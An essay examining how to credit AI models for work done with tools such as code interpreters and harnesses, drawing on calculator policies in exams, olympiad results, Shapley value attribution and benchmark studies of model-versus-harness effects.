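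- Recognising the need for a tool: one problem asked when the balance of one bank account would overtake that of another, which takes just over fifty rounds of the same small calculation. GPT-4 had Code Interpreter but worked through the rounds itself and got the answer wrong.
- Choosing a tool: GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it knows the date without any tool.
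- Stating the problem: GPT-4 tried to estimate a tiny probability by having Python run random trials, which would hardly ever produce the event in question.
- Judging and using the result: Wolfram Alpha returned a correct distance in metres, but the problem asked for astronomical units. GPT-4 made eight calls without managing to convert it.

A quick check would have exposed some wrong answers. In one problem, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had to calculate the entropy of a random whole number, which measures how uncertain its value is. It gave 0.9265, but the correct answer was 2.362. Entropy is a sum of positive terms, and the first three already add up to about 1.11, so 0.9265 was too low. Davis and Aaronson found that GPT-4 could sometimes tell that a tool's answer was nonsense, but not reliably, and could rarely work out what had gone wrong.

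Davis and Aaronson write that "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 had trouble putting a problem to a tool in a way that produced a useful answer, happened "often", but they don't give a total. Their marking of the 32 arbitrary numerical problems suggests that most wrong answers had an earlier cause. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored zero on 23 of the problems, and the recorded reason for 16 of those is "misunderstood problem" or "wrong analysis". The tables mention trouble with Wolfram Alpha's output in only two cases, and GPT-4 got most of the marks for both. These categories overlap, since a model that misunderstands a problem will also send the tool a bad request, and Davis and Aaronson themselves call applying such labels to AI "reckless anthropomorphism".

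Davis and Aaronson were confident that either tool made GPT-4 much stronger, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 alone, so the scores don't show how much the tools added. The comparison with o1-preview, which did better, is more informative. Davis doesn't say whether o1-preview ran code. If it did, it had much the same Python that GPT-4 had in 2023, and if not, it did the calculations itself, so the improvement came from the model in both cases. The problems and answers had been online for a year before the o1-preview tests, though Davis doubts that this made much difference.

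### Ready-made tools and programs written for the problem

A model that writes its own Tower of Hanoi program supplies the method, while one that calls `solve_hanoi` only passes in a number. The survey *Exploring the Reasoning Abilities of Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)* (2024) similarly distinguishes using existing tools from creating tools by programming.

A correct program is better evidence of a model's ability than a correct call to `solve_hanoi`, so the model deserves more credit for it. To write the program, the model had to decide what to calculate, in what order and when to stop, and a mistake in any of these would have made the answer wrong.

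The distinction is one of degree, since programs often contain ready-made parts. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025), a paper on why tools help language models, gives the example of a single line of Python that solves a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns. The line calls a library routine, so credit for the method belongs to whoever wrote the library. The model deserves credit for setting up the equations, which may have been the hard part if it had to derive them from a description in words.

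Their experiments include a clearer case of the model supplying the difficult part. It turned a geometry problem into a search for two whole numbers that satisfy an equation, then wrote a Python program to check each pair. In another example, the model already had a complete method and used Python as little more than a calculator, to avoid slips in a long series of vector calculations.

A model deserves less credit for writing a program that was already familiar to it, as Apple's team argued about its puzzles. Reproducing a textbook program is closer to choosing a ready-made tool, except that the tool was in the model's weights. An observer who sees only the finished program usually can't tell whether the model reproduced it or worked it out.

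### What a tool makes possible in principle

Lin and Xu offer two mathematical proofs that tools expand what a language model can do. The first compares the same model with and without a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns a random m-bit string to every input and always returns the same string for the same input. The model's task is to produce the string for a particular input.

Let p be the probability that the model with the oracle produces a complete correct solution. Without the oracle, the same model has to guess m bits, each with a one-in-two chance, so its probability of success is

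p × 2⁻ᵐ

With m = 20 and p = 0.9, this is less than one in a million. Lin and Xu count a solution as within a model's practical reach only if its probability meets a chosen threshold. For any long enough string, some threshold puts the solution within the model's reach only when it has the tool.

The proof depends on a problem that reasoning alone can't solve, because only the oracle contains the answer. A person likewise can't work out a stranger's telephone number without a directory. The proof therefore shows that a tool can supply missing information, which sceptics of machine understanding never denied. But the formula also includes the model's contribution, since p depends on whether the model makes the right call and uses the reply correctly, and even a perfect oracle doesn't help if p is zero.

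The theorem also states that every solution reachable without a tool remains reachable with one, because the model can always choose not to call the tool. This shows that every written solution remains possible, but not that the model will produce it as often as before. A model that has come to rely on its tool might produce some written solutions so rarely that they fall below the threshold.

The second proof is closer to how people use code. It limits the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's output and everything that passes to and from the tool. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out each check would take tens of millions, and more for a larger search. So for any limit, some problem is large enough that the program fits but the written working doesn't.

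This assumes that the interpreter's computing time is not counted and that its output is short. A program that printed a million Tower of Hanoi moves back into the model's context would also exceed the limit. Under those assumptions, the proof supports the intermediate view quite well. Lin and Xu point out that even if the model knows the method, it fails without a tool because the method takes too long to write out. A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that Python carried out the method.

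They also tested the idea on the 512 hardest suitable problems from a collection of competition maths. Two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, had 256 attempts at each problem, and one correct answer counted as solving it. The version trained to use Python solved 15.4 per cent of the 512 problems that the text-only version never solved, and failed on 1.8 per cent that the text-only version did solve. Part of this gain may come from training rather than the tool, because the Python version had extra training on maths problems and the paper describes the text-only model only as Qwen3-8B.

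Python helped even on problems that another AI model had rated as depending mainly on insight, with a gain of about 9 percentage points. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier use of code, the number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on a separate competition test stayed about the same.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

For tools that look up facts, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that a network can memorise only a limited number of unrelated facts. A network with P weights of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings, and it needs a different setting for every set of facts it might have to store. If it must store several attributes for each of N people, then

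P ≥ (N / b) × (log₂V₁ + log₂V₂ + …)

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the numbers of possible values for each attribute. In their experiments, a person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which together take about 31.2 bits. At the 2 bits per weight that earlier research found realistic, a million such people would require about 15.6 million weights.

Houliston and colleagues then proved that a network with at most eight layers can look up any number of people in a database. The network finds the attribute in the question, writes the start of a query, copies in the name, and copies the database's reply into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people. The proof assumes that the database is correct and that questions follow a fixed format. It does not show that training will find such a network. *T1* (2025) similarly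 shows that a model does not have to memorise anything about sums if a tool can check whether a + b = c.

Based on these results, the model deserves credit for being able to look facts up, but not for knowing them. Looking facts up in a fixed format is also a modest skill, because it is mostly copying. It is more impressive when the question is vague or the database contains errors, but the proof covers neither case.

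Houliston and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to send queries to a database. Networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised the facts anyway, and did worse on a new database than a model that always gives the same answer. Networks trained on more facts learned the general rule for making queries and could use databases they had never seen. A high score on the original database would not have distinguished the two groups.

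### Correct answers with worse reasoning

The main evidence against crediting models with good judgement about tools comes from *From Proof to Program*. The researchers collected 1,679 competition maths problems for which, in the opinion of an AI judge, Python was useful but not enough. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter. Where the final answers were correct, GPT-5 compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in its reasoning:

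| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Solution with code preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

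On average, code raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but the judge preferred the solutions without it by 52.4 to 47.6 per cent. Solutions with code also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions, 48.8 per cent against 46.2. They contained fewer arithmetic errors but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. The gap in reasoning generally widened as the models made more tool calls.

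The paper calls this tool-induced myopia, in which a model limits its reasoning to what the tool can compute. If asked for the smallest value of an expression, a model might try many numbers and report the smallest result it found, without proving that no other number gives a smaller one. Checking cases one by one can prove the answer if there are only 500 of them, but not if there are infinitely many. The interpreter runs the search as instructed, but the model misjudges what the result proves. Numerical testing can still be useful if the model doesn't stop there. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model guessed that the answer was √3, tested the guess numerically, and then constructed an algebraic proof.

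Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini gained far more accuracy from code than the other models did, and they were the only two whose solutions with code the judge preferred. This suggests that a model can get more out of a tool without reasoning worse, at least by this measure. However, a separate model that scores individual steps rated both of them lower with code, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 77.9 to 57.8 per cent. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models being compared, so it may have favoured solutions that resembled its own. The researchers read a sample of solutions and found the problem in 54.3 per cent, but they had picked those that scored worst on their automatic measures.

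When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints, the judge preferred its new solutions to its original code-assisted ones in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent. Further training on pairs of better- and worse-reasoned solutions raised the preference to 58.2 per cent and accuracy slightly, to 27.6 per cent. Some of the poor reasoning therefore came from habit rather than a limit on the model's ability.

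### Skill with particular tools

A model may use one tool well and another tool for the same job badly. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) reported that newer Claude models did worse than older ones with the file-editing tool in Pi, a programming harness. The tool takes a list of replacements, each with exactly two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the request. Older Claude models did not add such fields.

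In the rejected requests that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were exactly right, so the model had worked out the correct edit but got the request's format wrong. Opus 4.8 failed about 20 per cent of the time when continuing one user's long session, but never when Ronacher gave it a simple editing task in a fresh session. The errors also disappeared when he turned on a strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing any field that the tool description doesn't allow.

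Ronacher suspects the cause is training in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, or something similar. Its editing tool takes one old text and one new text, plus an optional extra setting. The harness silently drops fields it doesn't recognise, so if training rewards a finished edit, the model wouldn't be penalised for inventing a field. The model may also have learned that an edit can have an optional extra field, and make up a name for one when an unfamiliar tool has no such field. This is a hypothesis, since outsiders can't see how Anthropic trains its models, but it fits Anthropic's statement that Claude calls tools more reliably if it trained with them. Simon Willison (2026), another programmer, notes that OpenAI has also described training its models to use a particular editing tool.

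Other research partly supports the explanation. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) found that rewarding models only for completing tasks could severely reduce the precision of their tool calls, although those models called tools too often rather than inventing fields. *ToLeaP* reports that models often fail to apply what they have learned about tools to new ones. However, *Factored Agents* (2025) tested whether memorising particular tools makes a model worse at learning from its context, and found no change in a small model with 1.5 billion weights.

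Ronacher's evidence is narrow. He could reproduce the errors only with one user's sessions, and the OpenAI programming models he tried did not make them. His tests date from July 2026 and don't cover later models. Still, they show that a model described as good at using tools may do much better with some tools than with others. Claude Code would have dropped the invented fields and made the edit, so a model that looked unreliable in Pi would have looked competent there, even though its understanding of what to change was the same.

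## The view that it depends on what is being tested

Whether a model should lose marks for inventing a field in an editing request depends on what the tester wants to know. If the test measures whether the model can work out the right change to a program, the field is a clerical slip and the harness can ignore it. If the test measures whether the model can follow an unfamiliar tool's instructions, the field is a real failure. Designers of school and college tests treat calculators the same way. They first decide which ability to measure, which they call the construct, and then allow any tool that replaces only other skills. On this view, testers have to name the construct before they can say whether tool-assisted success counts.

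### A multiplication and a reservoir

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of the construct, meaning the ability the test is meant to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a question can undermine it. Construct-irrelevant difficulty arises when something other than that ability makes a question harder, such as English that some candidates can't follow in a maths question. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when candidates can get the answer without the ability. A calculator can remove the first problem or create the second, depending on the question.

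Suppose an arithmetic test asks for 48,271 × 90,653 to test whether an AI system can multiply whole numbers. If the system uses a calculator, the calculator does all the work that the examiner wanted to see the system do.

Suppose a test of mathematical modelling, which means turning a situation into mathematics, includes this question. A town of 48,271 people grows by 1.8 per cent a year, and its reservoir can supply 60,000. After how many full years will the town have outgrown the reservoir? The candidate has to see that each year's growth applies to a larger population, so after n years there are 48,271 × 1.018ⁿ people. That gives 59,794 after 12 years and 60,871 after 13, so the answer is 13. A candidate who adds the same 869 people every year gets 14, even with a calculator. Without one, a candidate who has the right formula must do a long series of multiplications, and one slip could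 make the answer wrong.

Two invented candidates show what this does to the scores. Ann sets up 80 per cent of modelling problems correctly but gets only 60 per cent of long calculations right. Ben sets up 50 per cent correctly and gets 96 per cent of calculations right. If the two kinds of error are independent and either one spoils the answer, they can expect these scores:

| Question | Ann | Ben |
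|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, no calculator | 60% | 96% |
| Arithmetic, calculator | 100% | 100% |
| Modelling, no calculator | 48% | 48% |
| Modelling, calculator | 80% | 50% |

The modelling test can distinguish the better modeller from the worse one only if they have a calculator. But a calculator makes the arithmetic test useless, just as Tower of Hanoi became useless as a test once Song and colleagues' models had Python.

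The same reasoning explains part of the dispute over Apple's puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models could carry out a long procedure, and a code interpreter would have carried it out for them. Lawsen asked whether models could state the procedure, and writing out 32,767 moves for 15 disks adds difficulty irrelevant to that question. Both tests could be valid for their own constructs, but it remains in dispute which construct deserves to be called reasoning.

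### What examination boards do

The SAT, a college entrance test in the United States, has changed its calculator rule twice in about a decade. When its publisher, College Board, redesigned the test in the early 2010s, it added a part of the maths section in which students could not use a calculator. College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) explains that college teachers valued fluency in arithmetic, and that the no-calculator part was meant to assure them that high scorers had it. Many parents and teachers also feared that students would come to depend on calculators. The digital SAT, which replaced the paper test for most American students in 2024, allows a calculator on every maths question and includes one in the testing software.

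College Board says it made the change because a single rule is easier to administer, students use calculators in their schoolwork and daily lives, and research on calculators in the classroom is mostly favourable. It also argues that strategic calculator use is part of the mathematical achievement that the SAT measures, so a calculator can't compromise the validity of the scores. Its question writers check that a calculator doesn't make a question trivial, and include some questions on which it hardly helps.

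The validity argument is close to circular, because a publisher that defines the construct to include calculator use has ruled out any conflict between calculator use and the construct. The framework's foreword describes the constructs as unchanged, yet a student who was poor at written arithmetic could lose marks for it on the paper test and may lose none on the digital one. Either the construct did change, or the old no-calculator part measured something that was never part of it.

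College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* still bans calculators with a computer algebra system, which rearranges formulas and solves equations exactly. Given x² − 6x + 7 = 0, such a calculator returns 3 ± √2, which may be all an algebra question asks for. Students must also delete stored programs that do algebra, and much the same reasoning would exclude `solve_hanoi` from a puzzle test. But College Board allows algebra systems on its Advanced Placement exams, which cover college-level material, and says they don't cause the same problem there. A student could therefore lose their SAT score for using a calculator that is allowed on an Advanced Placement exam.

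The boundary is less clear than the policy suggests. A permitted graphing calculator can plot the same equation and show that the curve crosses zero at about 1.586 and 4.414. If the question accepts decimals, a student can solve it this way without doing any algebra.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which monitors what American pupils know, applies different calculator rules to different parts of its maths assessment. According to *What Does the NAEP Mathematics Assessment Measure?*, a guide from the government's education statistics centre (NCES), pupils have no calculator for about two-thirds of the assessment and may use one for the other third. NAEP classifies a question as calculator-inactive if it neither requires nor suggests a calculator, neutral if it can be done either way, and active if it would be very difficult without one.

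AI testers could borrow this classification. A code interpreter should add little on inactive questions, so if scores rise there, testers should look for another cause, such as extra attempts or further training that came with the tool. Such training may explain part of the gain Lin and Xu found on problems that depend mainly on insight.

### A mathematics contest under other rules

A rule about calculators fixes only one of the conditions that affect a score. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao, a past Olympiad gold medalist, wrote that month that the meaning of such a score depends greatly on the resources used to achieve it. He added that he had no single result in mind.

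Olympiad contestants work alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Tao's list of ways in which a national team's leader might change this:

- give the students several days for each problem;
- rewrite the questions in a form that they find easier;
- let them use calculators, algebra software, proof-checking software, textbooks or the internet;
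- have all six work on the same problem together;
- suggest promising approaches and steer them away from dead ends;
- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best;
- withdraw the team quietly if nobody finds a good solution.

The students would still produce every solution. But Tao argues that some who might not win a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules.

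Only one item on the list concerns tools, and others can matter as much. Suppose each of six students has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. A leader who can recognise the correct solution would therefore be able to submit one 88 per cent of the time, without using any tools. The last item affects the published record even if it doesn't help anyone solve a problem, because readers never hear about the failures.

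OpenAI said its model had followed the contestants' rules, with the same time limits and no tools or internet. Google said its model explored several solutions in parallel, had access to a collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems, and had received general hints about Olympiad problems. If the model could consult the collection while it worked, it had something like a textbook. So the two scores of 35 don't necessarily measure the same thing. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's marks. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying that the organisers could not validate the AI models' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

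The blog post accepts Tao's objections but expresses doubt that they change much. It argues that nearly all school students would still score zero with most of the help on the list, so a gold-medal score is remarkable under any of these conditions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the models can't do difficult mathematics, but it doesn't help establish whether they are better than a human gold medallist, because both would have to be tested under the same conditions.

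### Effects with a technology and effects of it

A test taken with a calculator shows what a student can do with one, but using a calculator may also change what the student can do afterwards. In 1991, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's *Partners in Cognition* distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while somebody is working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes in the person that remain when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* compares this to a pianist using a metronome, who may keep better time while it is ticking or may become a more rhythmical player by practising with it. Salomon and his colleagues thought that both kinds of effect depended on whether people engaged thoughtfully with the technology.

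Measuring the effect with a tool and the effect of a tool requires different experiments. If a student scores 50 without a calculator and 85 with one on the same day, the effect with the calculator is 35 points. To find an effect of calculators, researchers must let one class use them in lessons for some time while a similar class does not, and then test both classes without calculators.

Researchers have done this often enough to combine the results in meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies. The main ones on schoolchildren differ in how they treat the final test:

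- *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 studies, some of them on college students. Calculators helped with computation, especially when students could also use them in the test, but there was little evidence that they helped with concepts.
- Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies. Using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every school year except the fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hinder them.
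- Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies. Students' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When the tests excluded calculators the results were mixed, but calculators in lessons did no overall harm.

The evidence that calculators affect how students perform while using them is stronger than the evidence that they affect what students can later do without them. In defending the digital SAT, College Board quotes Ellington's result for tests taken with calculators but not her result for tests taken without them, which is more relevant to parents' worry about dependence. College Board also reports a meta-analysis by Barton (2000) of 52 high school and college studies. It found gains in overall achievement and in understanding of concepts, but most of the studies found no effect on the ability to carry out procedures.

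These studies suggest that using calculators in lessons usually does little or no harm to a student's own arithmetic. This finding doesn't transfer easily to language models, because a student practises whenever they use a calculator, while a network keeps the same weights however many times it calls Python. Anything the interpreter adds in ordinary use is therefore an effect with it. To produce and measure an effect of the interpreter, developers would have to train the network on its own tool calls and then test it with the interpreter switched off.

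### Mistaking the web's knowledge for one's own

People cannot always tell the two kinds of effect apart in themselves. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, had one group search the web for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while another group did not search. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.

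The result also appeared when the second group read the same explanations without searching for them, so it was not simply due to having read more. Searching did not make people more confident about everything, since their ratings did not rise for questions about their own lives, which the web could not have answered.

Later work has found the effect again. Eliseev and Marsh repeated the comparison between people who searched and people who only read (*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, 2023). Ward used general-knowledge questions instead of explanations (*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, 2021). People who had answered them with Google expected to do better on a later test without Google.

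The original experiments asked people about their knowledge without outside sources. By that standard, which they had accepted, they were overestimating themselves, even if defenders of the extended mind could say they were right to count the web as part of what they knew. The experiments measured confidence rather than ability, and their subjects were people, not AI systems. They still give anyone who wants to know what a tool's user can do alone a reason to test the user without the tool rather than rely on the user's own estimate.

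### Learning arithmetic first

Examination boards can usually take a student's schooling for granted, which weakens the comparison between a model and a student with a calculator. A seventeen-year-old who takes the SAT has normally had years of arithmetic lessons. A college that sees a good score can assume the student has other knowledge the test didn't measure, because it knows roughly what schools teach and in what order. A model hasn't had that schooling, so its success with a tool doesn't justify the same assumptions.

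In another series of posts, Tao explains why the lessons matter even to people who will use software for the rest of their careers. Mathematicians now routinely do algebra by computer, but they learned to do it by hand first and can use that experience to run "sanity checks" on the results. He argues that students will still need the manual skills to interpret results, ask the software good questions and manage when it is unavailable. He mentions that naval academies still teach the trigonometry that satellite navigation replaced, and that ships carry printed tables for emergencies.

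Suppose a faulty interpreter returns 4,375,910,964 for 48,271 × 90,653. Someone who knows arithmetic can reject this at once, since the product of two odd numbers is never even. They can also round the numbers to 50,000 and 90,000 to estimate an answer near 4.5 billion, which would expose an error such as a missing digit. Neither check requires long multiplication, but someone who had only ever used a calculator would be unlikely to think of them.

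The four-digit products in Baherwani and colleagues' tests showed that models have learned some arithmetic. But a model may have advanced skills without the simpler ones that students learn first, so a tester can't infer the simple skills from the advanced ones. GPT-4, for example, could write a program to calculate entropy but didn't notice that the answer was impossible.

The order of learning is not important in itself, though. A model that reliably notices wrong results has what the arithmetic lessons were supposed to provide, regardless of when it learned to do so. A tester can check this directly by having the tool occasionally return a wrong answer, or by adding a part without tools, as NAEP does. We don't usually withdraw credit from an accountant who has forgotten long division. We trust them with a spreadsheet because of what they can still do, such as spotting a total that is ten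 times too large.

### When the construct is general intelligence

For a school test, somebody has the authority to define what the test is meant to measure. The National Assessment Governing Board oversees the framework for NAEP, and College Board surveys college teachers about the skills their students need. The choice still depends partly on values. College Board's case for calculators includes fairness to students with disabilities, and it cites researchers who say that banning calculators "underestimates the mathematical performance of college students". That claim is true only if mathematical performance includes using a calculator, which the two sides dispute.

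No comparable body defines general intelligence, so in practice the people who build a test decide what the term means. The test designers' rule gives them little help. It allows a tool that replaces a skill outside the construct, but no skill is outside a construct that includes every intellectual skill. Read strictly, the rule would then exclude the calculator, the search engine and perhaps even scrap paper. Hendrycks and his co-authors come close to this position when they treat using web search in place of recall as a way to disguise a weakness.

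Someone else could define general intelligence as the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems using whatever is available. People have made tools throughout their history, and under this definition choosing or building the right tool is central to intelligence. A test without tools would then leave out much of what it is meant to measure, a fault that Messick called construct under-representation. Whether using an interpreter is cheating or a necessary part of the test therefore depends on the definition, and no measurement can show which definition is correct.

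A tester can still have good or bad reasons for choosing a definition. An employer who wants to know how much office work a system could take over has reason to allow the tools office workers use, while a psychologist comparing a network's memory with a person's has reason to forbid web search. Comparing a system with people also requires testing both under similar conditions, since a model with Python may beat someone with a pencil but lose to the same person with Python.

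It is easier to suspect that a definition of the tested ability was chosen for bad reasons when it appears after the results. A company benefits from a generous definition if its system does well with tools, and a critic can always propose a stricter one after a model has passed. Both are harder to do if the definition and the permitted tools are published before the test. Tao applied a similar standard in July 2025, when he said he would not comment on any company's own report of its competition results unless it had disclosed its method before the competition.

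## Whether credit can be divided between model and tool

When a tester lets a model use a code interpreter, the test gives one score for the two together. The usual way to find out how much the model contributed to that score is ablation, which means removing one component and measuring how much performance falls.

Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of problems alone and 90 per cent with an interpreter. The interpreter alone solves none, since it has no code to run. In an ablation test, removing the interpreter lowers the score by 70 points and removing the model lowers it by 90. These losses add up to 160 points, although the system scored only 90, because 70 of the points require both components and are counted twice. So although both losses are real, they can't both be shares of the system's score.

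### The Shapley split

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Add the participants one at a time in every possible order, record how much each adds on arrival, and take the average:

| Order | Model adds | Interpreter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 20 | 70 |
| Interpreter first | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 35 |

The shares now add up to 90. A quicker way to get the same shares is to credit each component with what it achieves alone, 20 and 0, and then give each half of the 70 points that require both.

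The calculation requires a score for every combination of components, and assumes that a system with none of them would score zero. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two components that always add the same amount get the same share.
- A component that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If a tester adds the scores from two tests together, each component's share is the sum of its shares on the two tests.

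The condition about equal contributions is the easiest to dispute. Neither component can earn any of the 70 joint points without the other, so the rule gives each half. But the model determined what to calculate, while the interpreter only ran the code. Someone who thinks this difference should count could give the model three-quarters of the joint points, making the overall split 72.5 to 17.5, and no measurement would prove them wrong.

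The split also depends on how many components the tester lists. Suppose the tester counts the harness separately, and the interpreter is useless without it. Earning the 70 points now takes all three components, so each gets a third of them. The model's share falls from 55 to about 43, and the harness and the interpreter get about 23 each, even though the system and its scores haven't changed.

### Bricks and mortar

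In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, there is no natural way to divide the effect between them. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. But if one of them only makes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would not show how much of the wall is due to each man. A model that writes Python and an interpreter that runs it are like the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks.

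Lewontin was writing about genes and environment. Scientists who can't say how much of one plant's height is due to fertiliser often ask how much of the *variation* in height among many plants goes with differences in fertiliser. This question has a numerical answer, but Lewontin pointed out that the answer depends on which plants and conditions are in the sample. It therefore doesn't show how much fertiliser matters in general.

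The same thing happens with models and tools. Suppose a stronger and a weaker model get these scores, in per cent:

| | No tool | Interpreter A | Interpreter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 20 | 90 | 88 |
| Weaker model | 5 | 85 | 83 |

When having no tool is compared with having interpreter A, the tool accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in scores and the model for 2 per cent. When interpreter A is compared with interpreter B, the tool's share falls to 14 per cent and the model's rises to 86 per cent, even though interpreter A does the same work in both studies.

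Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which is the full table of what each genotype produces in each environment. Such a table is hard to obtain for people, because nobody can raise the same child twice. It is much easier to obtain for AI systems, since a tester can run any model with any compatible tool.

### Giving a weaker model the same tool

One column of such a table is often more useful than a division of credit. With interpreter A, the stronger model scores 90 and the weaker one 85, so choosing the stronger model adds 5 points. If the weaker model scored only 30 with the interpreter, choosing the stronger one would add 60 points. The Shapley split for the stronger model would be 55 to 35 in both cases, because the calculation doesn't use the weaker model's scores.

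By this measure, a strong model adds nothing to a system that has the ready-made `solve_hanoi`. But the result always depends on which weaker model the tester chose. A small gap near the top of the scale can also be misleading, because going from 85 to 90 per cent removes a third of the remaining errors.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o on 15 simulated customer-service tasks in each of four harnesses. Sonnet scored between 53 and 73 per cent depending on the harness, and Haiku between 47 and 67. One harness tripled the gap between them. With 15 tasks and a single attempt at each, one task is worth almost 7 points, so the tripling may be due to chance. But it illustrates why testers should compare models in the harness that people will use.

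In a cybersecurity test by Riegler and colleagues, the model had only 1.2 billion weights, and the harness was responsible for nearly all of what the system found. They also cite work in which a leading model's success rate varied about fourfold between harnesses, so the wrong component can get the credit even when the model is strong.

### Whether the harness explains more than the model

Several research teams have varied models and harnesses separately on real tasks. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, is one of the broadest analyses and uses the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records accuracy and cost for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. It typically runs each model in a general-purpose harness and in one designed for the test.

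Gundlach and colleagues first converted accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends. On this scale, going from 94 to 95 per cent counts for almost five times as much as going from 50 to 51. They then predicted the converted scores in three steps:

1. They used only the cost of a run and the test it belonged to. This explained about 52 per cent of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of predictors.
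2. They added the identity of the model and measured the improvement.
3. They went back to the first step, added the identity of the harness instead, and measured that improvement.

The harness improved the prediction more than the model did. In the most extreme cases, replacing the general-purpose harness with a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a saving of that size is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

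The choice of harness also changed how the models ranked. On GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files, any two models had only a 58 per cent chance of ranking in the same order in both harnesses, compared with 50 per cent if the rankings were unrelated. The specialised harness for GAIA helped some models and hurt others, whereas the one for a test of scientific programming made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run.

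In the comparison between harness and model, most harnesses appear on only one test, so it is hard to tell a good harness from an easy test, although the first step is meant to help with this. The specialised harnesses may also be tuned too closely to their tests. Better models usually cost more to run, so adjusting for cost at the start probably removes part of the model's advantage. The finding is therefore about performance for the money, and doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model to somebody who only wants the highest score.

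### Why other studies disagree

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) defend a similar conclusion about leading models of comparable ability on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, six models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9 to 55.4 per cent, when moved from that harness to Anthropic's Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that published scores on the related test SWE-bench differed about as much between harnesses as between models.

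Other work points firmly the other way. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The main results are:

| Study | What it measured | Models | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Range of scores | 4.9 points | 9.5 points |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | Median range of scores | 12.0 points | 15.6 points |
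| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Range of estimated effects | 45.1 points | 8.7 points |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Share of variation in results on single tasks | 2.7% | 0.3% |

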